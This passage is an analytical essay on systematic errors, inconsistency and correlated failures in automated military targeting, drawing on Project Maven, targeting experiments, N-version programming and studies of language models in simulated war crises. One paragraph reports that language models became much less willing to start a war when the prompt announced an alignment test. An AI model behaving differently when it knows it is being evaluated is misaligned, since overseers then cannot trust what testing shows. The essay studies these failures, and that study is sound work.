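Finally, the example assumes that the size of the bias is known. With a bias of 0.4, the noiseless machine would give the lookalikes a score of 1.9 and strike none of them. With a bias of 0.6, it would strike them all. The officers would strike 460 lookalikes at the lower bias and 540 at the higher one. An army that slightly misjudged its officers' bias could therefore still predict their death toll fairly well, but the same mistake about the machine could mean 1,000 unexpected deaths.

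## Where automated targeting gets its systematic errors, and how consistent it is

In the threshold example, the machine had a known bias and no noise. In real software, the bias comes from data and from choices people make while building and using it, and there is sometimes noise too. Running the program again does not average the bias away, because a mistake in its data affects every case of the same kind in the same way.

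Much of the public evidence comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone footage. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that American forces use for intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) explains that image-recognition models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, each shown in a yellow box. Analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike on the same screen.

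### Labels made by analysts

Image-recognition programs learn from pictures that people have labelled. Maven's training set had at least 4 million, according to the *Project Maven* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Each label is someone's opinion of what the picture shows, and the trained program reproduces the usual opinion about pictures of that kind.

Training can remove some of the analysts' mistakes. If hurried analysts mistake farm tools for rifles in 300 of 1,000 images of men carrying tools on their shoulders, and nothing visible distinguishes those 300 images from the rest, a program that learns the most common label will label all 1,000 correctly. It is then more accurate than the analysts, much as Goldberg's models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. But if the analysts expect rifles in that district and mislabel 700 of the images, the program will label every tool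 a rifle. Its error rate will be 100 percent, compared with the analysts' 70 percent, and training it on more images labelled by the same analysts will not lower it.

Labels for people are less reliable than labels for objects. Anyone with a clear enough picture can confirm that an object is a tank, but "combatant" is a conclusion about a person that nobody may ever check. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), a lawyer on a UN advisory body on AI warns that too little variety in the data could lead software to treat all civilian men as combatants. If fighters misused one school bus, the software might also class every school bus as a lawful target. Both cases are hypothetical, but they follow from how such programs learn.

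### Features that civilians share

Sensors can't detect membership of an armed group, so software has to infer it from sensor data and records of such things as a person's age, sex, movements, phone use and contacts. Civilians share all of these features to some extent.

In an invented town, 1,000 of the 20,000 men of fighting age are fighters. Sixty percent of the fighters regularly travel at night, compared with 10 percent of the other men. Half of the night travellers in each group often change phones.

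| Men the software flags | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men of fighting age | 1,000 | 19,000 | 95% |
| Those who also travel at night | 600 | 1,900 | 76% |
| Those who also change phones often | 300 | 950 | 76% |

The third feature looks like additional evidence, but it halves both groups and so leaves the civilian share unchanged.

Watching the same people for longer can make the error worse. Night travellers are six times as common among the fighters as among the civilians, so one night trip raises the odds that a man is a fighter from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24 percent. If the software treats each further trip as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by six each time and puts the probability at 92 percent after three nights. But a baker who travels to work every night is no more likely to be a fighter on the third night than on the first,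 so the correct figure is still 24 percent.

Automated targeting can also treat location as evidence of hostility. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an argument for accepting less accurate recognition in a war over the Pacific. The argument is that once civilian ships have had time to leave an area of sea, everything still there is essentially hostile. The software then only has to detect that something is there, because anything in the area is assumed to be an enemy. That assumption is wrong about every fishing boat that stayed.

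Detecting an object correctly is therefore not enough. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven picked out a vehicle that American personnel had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. The software was right by the usual measure of image recognition, since there really was a vehicle, but that measure doesn't cover whether the men inside were a threat.

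### Records that go out of date

A target database keeps returning facts that were accurate when entered, even if they are now out of date, until someone changes them. On the first day of the 2026 war, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. The school had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

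If 3 percent of the correct entries in a database become wrong each year and nobody reviews them, about 26 percent will be wrong after ten years. A list of military sites contains only places that someone once judged to be military, so a listed site that has since become civilian is a potential false positive. New military sites missing from the list cause false negatives, but these don't offset the false positives because they don't reduce the risk to people at the converted sites.

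Human planners who rely on the same database make the same mistake, and ten officers who consult the same old entry still have only one piece of evidence. But an officer may happen to know the town or notice a playground in a recent photograph. Software can catch the error in a similar way only if its builders have connected it to recent images and designed it to look for conflicts between them and the database.

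### Conditions unlike those in training

Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) states that machine-learning programs recognise patterns reliably only in conditions that match their training. An Air Force experiment disclosed in December 2021 shows how badly one can perform in other conditions. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports how Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described the experiment.

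The experimental program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was only about 25 percent.

The program was right 25 percent of the time but estimated that it was right 90 percent of the time, which Simpson found more worrying than the low accuracy. People sometimes misreport these figures as a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 percent. An army that trusted the estimate would expect 10 wrong identifications in every 100 and get 75. Accepting only high-confidence identifications would not have helped much, because the program was, in Simpson's words, "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data. The experiment changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it doesn't show which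 change caused the errors.

More images from the original angle would not have fixed this. Developers of driverless cars can collect the examples they lack, but Defense One points out that armed forces may have a lot of one kind of imagery and very little of any other. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images derived from real ones, but any mistake in generating those images also enters the training data.

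Maven has had similar trouble. In its first deployment, in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project. During one raid, though, it found someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. It did worse outside deserts, which made up most of its training data.

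In those tests the software made 40 mistakes per 100 objects, while the analysts made 16. The software's other errors outweighed any gain from consistency, so the premise that automation adds less bias than the noise it removes was false for that version and that task. The figures do not separate missed objects from false alarms, a distinction that matters a great deal for civilians.

These results are old for a fast-moving field, and CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024. Newer public evidence on accuracy is thin. The Pentagon inspector general's final report on part of the programme, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. An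 Air Force exercise in 2025 tested a different task, planning how to strike a given set of targets. AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked.

Developers can correct some of these errors quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. The long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv gave them many clear examples to train on, but no comparable set of examples exists for civilians who resemble fighters.

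### Equally good programs that disagree

The developers of a perfectly consistent program could easily have built another that passed the same tests but gave different answers about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on this and related effects. They trace the differences to developers' choices about data, features and type of model. Developers make some of these choices deliberately and others out of habit, such as using a popular method without checking that it suits the task. The clearest example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the program receives its examples.

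Some arithmetic shows how much two equally accurate programs can differ. If each misclassifies a share *e* of people, and both misclassify the same share *s*, then for a yes-or-no question:

share of people on whom they disagree = 2 × (*e* − *s*)

Suppose two programs classify the same 10,000 people, each with an error rate of 10 percent, so each misclassifies 1,000. If 600 of those people are the same, the programs classify 800 people differently. The programs would score the same on a test that measures only accuracy, but whether each of those 800 people appears on a target list depends on which program the army happens to adopt.

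This kind of chance operates each time a different officer comes on duty, but with software it operates only once, during development. If three of ten equally good versions would flag a certain man, his chance of being flagged is 30 percent until the army picks a version. After that, it is either zero or 100 percent, and it is the same at every base that uses the software.

If each monthly update had an independent 30 percent chance of flagging the man, he would have a 99 percent chance of being flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.7¹²). Successive versions share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but frequent retraining does bring back some of the variation that automation was supposed to remove. An army could reduce that variation by training several versions and acting only when they agree, but Ganesh and colleagues note that training many versions of a large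 model can be very expensive.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are even less consistent. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System uses them to help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, to suggest courses of action and to find patterns in thousands of image detections. A language model builds its answer from short pieces of text, normally choosing each one partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely piece.

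In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a scenario about a confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each model had to advise the American president in its own words. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 pairs, and repeated the procedure 20 times for each model.

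They scored each pair from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they first altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

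All five models gave answers that differed in substance. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting sailors use non-lethal force against Chinese maritime militia.

The researchers also set the temperature to zero and gave the models 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The answers still varied more than they would have if only their wording differed. For most of the models tested this way, rewording the prompt caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words may therefore get different advice, so part of the noise again depends on who is on duty.

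More recent models still vary from run to run. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. They asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of prompts. The figure ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

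Requiring all five runs to agree is a strict test. A model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt would pass on only about 44 percent of prompts. At least four of its runs would agree on about 84 percent of prompts, but in the experiment at least four runs agreed on only 67 percent. The models therefore answer many prompts fairly consistently but give very mixed answers to others.

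Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. For 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, the model gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt in another run.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Average willingness was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when a single sentence at the start of the prompt announced a test of alignment with human values. Willingness fell in all 20 models.

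The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This happened mainly because success and domestic support lost influence, as the relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. An army that approves a model after an openly announced safety test may therefore find the model less cautious in use than it was in the test.

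None of these experiments included human participants, so they can't show whether language models are noisier than officers. They also tested advice about crises and wars, where there are more reasonable answers than in identifying a tank in an image. A model restricted to a few labels, with fixed wording and a temperature of zero, would probably be more consistent. Still, the experiments show that machine-produced advice can be inconsistent.

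### Where the noise goes

Automation removes noise when a single version of a conventional program receives identical input. In practice, some variation disappears, some remains, and some moves to an earlier stage, where it becomes bias.

| Source of variation | Fixed recognition program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on duty | Removed | Partly returns through the wording of requests |
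| Same case on another day | Removed until the next update | Added by random sampling |
| Camera angle, image quality and data entry | Remains | Remains |
| Training data, random seed and choice of model | Becomes a fixed error, which updates can change | Becomes a fixed tendency, which updates can change |

The purpose that developers and commanders choose for the software also becomes a fixed tendency in its output. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that current systems mainly serve to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Officers differ in how eagerly they look for targets, and using software for this purpose replaces that variation with a uniformly aggressive search.

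The choice of supplier can have a similar effect. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. Both are older models that nobody had adapted for military use, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap shows that bias can differ greatly between products. After a contract dispute in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's Claude, the language model in the Maven Smart System. If another company's model replaces it, the advice that officers receive about acceptable harm could change without anyone deciding to change it.

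An army can look for this hidden variation with a noise audit of its software. It would run the same few hundred cases through several retrained versions, several language models and several wordings of each request, and count how often the recommendation changed. Disagreement on an individual case would also be a useful warning, since inconsistent answers often mean that a language model has little basis for any of them. Agreement would prove much less, because ten versions of the Air Force program, all trained on missiles seen at an oblique angle, might well have given the same wrong answers about the images from above.

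## How shared errors scale

An error rate shows how many mistakes to expect, but not whether they will happen one at a time or all together. People who argue for automation assume this timing makes no difference.

Error correlation (ρ) is how much an error in one decision raises the chance of the same error in another. When ρ is 0, a mistake about one person makes a mistake about the next no more likely, and when ρ is 1, an army gets either every decision right or every decision wrong.

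Suppose an army makes *n* decisions, each with a probability *p* of being wrong. Give each decision a score of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the scores add up to the number of errors. The variance of one score, which is the square of its standard deviation, is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of these separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of decisions. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, and each adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Therefore:

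variance of total errors = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 10 percent, the variance of the number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*) = 90 if the errors are independent. The more correlated the errors are, the further the total is likely to be from its average.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
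| 0.3 | 100 | 165 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |

If 1,000 decisions a month each have a 10 percent chance of error, the average is 100 errors a month, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the total will be between about 81 and 119 in 95 percent of months. If they are perfectly correlated, each month has a 10 percent chance of 1,000 errors and a 90 percent chance of none. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the errors in each pair of decisions makes the standard deviation of the total more than three times what it would be if they were independent, because 1,000 decisions form almost half a million pairs.

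The number of errors varies less when the cases are of different kinds. If the 1,000 cases fall into ten unrelated kinds of 100 each, and the program gets each kind entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard deviation is about 95 errors instead of 300.

### How correlation can raise the death toll

The expected number of errors is 100 in every row of the table, so correlation alone does not raise average harm. Someone whose top priority is to avoid any mistaken strike should prefer the last row, which has a 90 percent chance of none. But correlation can raise the average death toll in three ways.

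A large disaster may do more harm than many small ones combined. Suppose each mistaken strike wounds one civilian who will live if doctors treat him, and the local hospital can treat 200 people a month. With independent errors, about 100 wounded arrive each month and all of them live. With perfectly correlated errors, there is a one in ten chance each month that 1,000 arrive and 800 die, which averages 80 deaths a month. Correlated errors can also do less harm, since 1,000 wrong strikes in a month may shock a government into stopping the campaign, while scattered mistakes go on for years.

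A shared error also repeats until someone notices it. Suppose one officer in ten would mistake a funeral for a gathering of fighters. Over 60 funerals, the officers on duty would make the mistake about six times. A program with a one in ten chance of having the same flaw would make the mistake either 60 times or never, which also averages six. The program does worse if the officers learn from one another's mistakes while it stays the same. Disagreement between officers often prompts a second look, but a program that always gives the same answer produces no disagreement to prompt one.

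The loss of independent checks raises the average most directly. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of mistaken recommendations, then:

share that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of mistaken recommendations, 1 percent get past both when their errors are independent, and 5.5 percent do when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. Out of 1,000 mistaken recommendations, that means 55 get past both reviewers instead of 10, although each reviewer is equally accurate in both cases.

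Adding reviewers may not help much. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of mistakes. Half the time, all the reviewers rely on the same report, so they catch or miss a mistake together, and the rest of the time they judge independently. Adding a third reviewer then cuts the share of mistakes that everyone misses only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below 5 percent.

Correlation between reviewers' errors matters even more when the reviewers are good. Two reviewers who each miss 1 percent of mistakes would both miss 1 mistake in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but about 50 in 10,000 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

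Independent reviewers also block more valid targets than reviewers whose errors are correlated. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of valid targets and both must approve a strike, independent reviewers block 19 percent of valid targets. With an error correlation of 0.5, they block 14.5 percent. An army that counts only the valid targets it misses will therefore prefer reviewers who tend to make the same errors.

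### Separate programs with the same faults

Engineers have long tried to create independent checks through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using a task close to targeting. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor at it.

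Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program without discussing the work. Every version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two of those tests.

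Even a modest correlation between two programs' failures can make them fail together much more often. In a million tests, a program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If those failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on the same test about twice. They did so 325 times, although the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22.

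About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students forgot one of the two ways that can happen. Knight and Leveson had already removed ambiguities from the instructions in an earlier experiment, so they blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and theirs were no longer than about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The critics would also have trouble proving that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that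 no experiment can establish this at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Forty-eight programs, written by five AI coding tools in three programming languages, passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

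Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Two sound programs could outvote a faulty one, including the very poor program that caused more than half of all the failures. But the worst groups of three failed 419 tests, because at least two of their members had the same fault.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting achieved only 43 or 44 percent of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all the programs. An army that wants a second opinion from software should therefore get it from a different model, but should expect less than half the benefit calculated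 by assuming independence.

### Language models as each other's checkers

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them in different ways. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

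Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An army that asked one language model to check another's target recommendations would face the same problem.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, since the human range comes from other research and none of the forecasts concerned targets. But it suggests that using three models may be little better than using one, and that people's errors are also far from independent.

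### When a better algorithm makes the group worse

Algorithmic monoculture means using one algorithm, or several built from shared parts, to make all decisions of a given kind. The obvious danger is an unexpected failure that affects everyone at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when no such failure occurs and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

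In a hypothetical military case, one of three buildings hides a missile launcher. Two units may each strike one building, and the second chooses from the remaining two. Each unit has an officer who identifies the right building half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. A program identifies the right building 70 percent of the time and otherwise ranks them at random. An officer's first choice is right 67 percent of the time and the program's is right 80 percent of the time, so each unit on its own does better with the program.

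If both units use the program, they strike its first and second choices and hit the launcher 90 percent of the time. If they use their own officers, the first officer hits it 67 percent of the time. When the first misses, the second finds it three times in four, which brings the total to 92 percent. The officers do better because the second brings new information, while the program's second choice comes from the same ranking that produced the wrong first choice. The program is better for the pair only when it identifies the right building more than 75 percent of the time.

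In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from the same candidates. The model assumes that the candidates have one true ranking, that the firms' human evaluators err independently, and that the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. It also assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either is on average better than its second choice, and that the second firm to choose does better when the first is less accurate. Under these assumptions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though they would make better hires if neither used it.

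Using a few missiles to hunt a few launchers fits this model fairly well, because the launchers have definite locations and a second missile at the same building is wasted. Decisions about whether a man is a fighter fit it much less well. If one unit strikes him, the next unit does not have to strike the second most suspicious man, since it can hold fire. Officers in one army also have too much in common for their errors to be independent. Rival firms cannot order each other to use different methods, but a commander can order two units to do so.

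### The same people every time

Shared algorithms can also change who bears the errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied how often every algorithm in a group fails the same individual. They divided the observed rate by the rate expected if the algorithms failed independently. By this measure, the two reviewers who jointly miss 5.5 percent of mistakes instead of 1 percent would score 5.5.

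The researchers trained models on German credit records and US census data, giving the models either the same people's records or different people's. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, with some exceptions. Accuracy was almost identical either way, so testing accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit comparing groups could miss it. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In the image tests, the models built without one overlapped most in whom they failed.

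Some of these failures come from gaps in the data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show that if the shared data contain nobody from a small group, every model trained on them may fail the same member of that group. Beekeepers, who often move their hives at night, might make up one in 1,000 of a region's people. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no beekeepers, and ten models trained on a sample without beekeepers would all lack information about them. Retraining helps when errors come from randomness in training, but here only more data would help. A random sample of 5,000 people would have less than a 1 percent chance of including no beekeepers.

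The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that repeated failure wrongs the people who suffer it. On their view, an arbitrary rejection by one employer is usually no great injustice, but the same arbitrary rejection by every employer shuts a person out of work. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues build on this argument in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) and note that it applies even if an algorithm's overall accuracy is high.

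Part of the argument does not apply to killing, because a job applicant loses more with each rejection, while a mistaken strike does all its harm to its victim the first time. The rest applies well. An applicant who meets a biased manager can try elsewhere, and a beekeeper who looks suspicious to one officer may be safe under the next. But if the same software assesses the beekeeper in every district, he cannot escape its mistake by moving. He may also face arrest at checkpoints because of the same score before anyone fires at him.

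Creel bases the objection on what people could reasonably refuse to accept, given the alternatives. The beekeeper has a strong complaint if the army could easily correct the error, for instance by collecting data on people who work at night. His complaint is weaker if the only alternative is officers who would kill more people in total, because their additional victims could object too.

### What the critics get right

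Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the dangers are overstated, even though Raghavan helped prove the result about the two firms. Their main reply to Creel is that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left out whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though a shared algorithm may change which ten.

This reply does not work for strikes, because an army does not have to kill a fixed number of people. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the case is different where nothing limits the number of identical decisions, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor. They leave criminal justice for future research. A threshold for strikes is more like the awards than the jobs.

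Targeting also differs from hiring in a way that sometimes favours the shared algorithm. Variety among employers helps an applicant because he needs only one to accept him, whereas a civilian is safe only if every unit leaves him alone. Suppose ten units can each strike on the advice of their own program, and each program wrongly flags 10 percent of civilians. If the errors are independent, a civilian has a 65 percent chance of being flagged by at least one program. If all ten units use the same program, his chance is 10 percent. Variety among programs protects him only if several must agree before anyone fires.

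Hedden and Raghavan also object that the case against monoculture assumes human errors are independent. They point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Officers share doctrine, training and intelligence reports, which can mislead all of them at once. In the example of 1,000 decisions, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, the range for human forecasters, would give a standard deviation of 95 to 165. The average correlation among the three language models, 0.77, would give about 263. If officers resemble forecasters, replacing them with one such model would multiply the standard deviation by about 1.6 to 2.8. If officers' errors were independent, the increase would be much larger, from 9.5 to about 263.

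A shared system can also combine different estimates. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring, firms that shared the average of many independent estimates chose the best candidates. Firms that each relied on their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. Goldberg found the same advantage in averaging his psychologists' ratings. An army could likewise combine several programs and give all its units the result, but it would have to pay for separate sensors, data and analysts to get estimates with different errors. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the expense may make such combinations impractical. They add that bias may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in many, though this would help an army only if it looked for bias.

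### Whether to leave some decisions to chance

Creel proposes that employers add some randomness to their screening so that the same people are not rejected every time. The philosopher John Broome gives a reason for this, arguing that when people have equal claims to something they cannot divide, fairness requires that each have an equal chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this applies to jobs, because better-qualified candidates have stronger claims.

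Civilians have equal claims not to be killed, so in that respect Broome's principle fits strikes better than it fits jobs. But a lottery makes sense when something is scarce, as when two patients need the only available kidney. An army can spare every civilian by holding fire. Making a program strike some people it classifies as harmless would spread the risk more evenly only by killing people for no military reason.

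A more defensible proposal is to spare a random share of the people the program flags. This saves civilians, but a higher threshold usually saves more. Suppose a program flags 100 men, of whom 50 have a 60 percent chance of being fighters and 50 have a 90 percent chance. Sparing 50 of the 100 at random would leave an average of 12.5 civilians among those still targeted, while raising the threshold to spare the 60 percent group would leave an average of 5.

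| Policy | Civilians killed, on average | Fighters killed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Strike all 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Spare a random half | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Spare the 50 less certain cases | 5 | 45 |

If the program's probabilities are right, the higher threshold kills fewer civilians and more fighters than the lottery. But if a shared error led the program to rate 50 beekeepers as 90 percent likely to be fighters, the higher threshold would kill all 50. The lottery would kill 25 of them and about 10 civilians from the other group, or about 35 in total. Randomness therefore offers some protection against an undetected bias, but it is a poor substitute for a second source of evidence, which could spare the beekeepers without also sparing half the fighters.

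Chance also protects people less when the army assesses them repeatedly. If a lottery spares a beekeeper half the time, he has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving ten separate draws. To give him a lasting benefit, the army would have to draw once and keep to the result, even if he were a fighter.

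## Targeting errors before machine learning

Whether software should replace people in lethal decisions depends partly on how often people get them wrong. The fullest records of human targeting mistakes come from the American wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Air defence has a record of automated mistakes from before machine learning, because its crews have relied for decades on computers that classify aircraft using rules written by engineers.

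### How people mistook civilians for fighters

Attacks kill civilians in two main ways. In collateral damage, an attack on a real enemy also hits civilians nearby. In misidentification, a false positive, the attackers mistake civilians for the enemy. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper that the analyst Larry Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, names misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, citing the military's 2010 Joint Civilian Casualty Study. American forces had worked much harder on reducing collateral damage, but more accurate bombs do not protect civilians who are mistaken for the enemy.

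Lewis's paper gives no percentage or number of incidents for this finding. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), published later by his employer, the research organisation CNA, uses an analysis of several thousand real incidents to divide civilian harm into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification.

Many of the misidentifications that Lewis describes began in self-defence. Soldiers shot a driver who ignored warnings to stop at a checkpoint, or called in an air strike on people digging beside a road. In July 2002 the crew of an American gunship saw gunfire from the ground at Deh Rawud and attacked what turned out to be a wedding party. In each case civilians did something that fighters also do, which makes them lookalikes in the threshold model. If most soldiers read such behaviour the same way, the error is bias.

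Local knowledge may have reduced this error. Lewis notes that operations international troops carried out with Afghan forces tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than those they carried out alone. He suggests that local soldiers can better tell a threat from normal behaviour. The two kinds of operation may also have differed in other ways.

The share of cases attributed to misidentification depends on the war and on who investigates. In December 2021 the New York Times published Azmat Khan's review of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mainly from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon attributed 4 percent of cases to misidentification. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

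Part of the contrast with Afghanistan may come from the type of fighting, since troops who fear an attack have less time to check a target than planners who choose a building in advance. But military records are also especially likely to omit misidentifications, because an army that still believes its original identification records the dead as fighters, as US Africa Command did after the strike near El Buur.

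Soldiers' error rates also changed with their orders. After an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009, commanders of the international force in Afghanistan emphasized avoiding civilian casualties much more and encouraged soldiers to wait when they could. Lewis reports that the force then caused fewer civilian casualties, and fewer per incident in air strikes, without apparent harm to its missions or its own safety. The size of the improvement is uncertain because reliable counts began only in 2009, the year of the reform. Still, it suggests that there is no single human error rate to compare software against, since a program that outperformed the soldiers of 2008 might do worse than those of 2010.

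### A team that agreed

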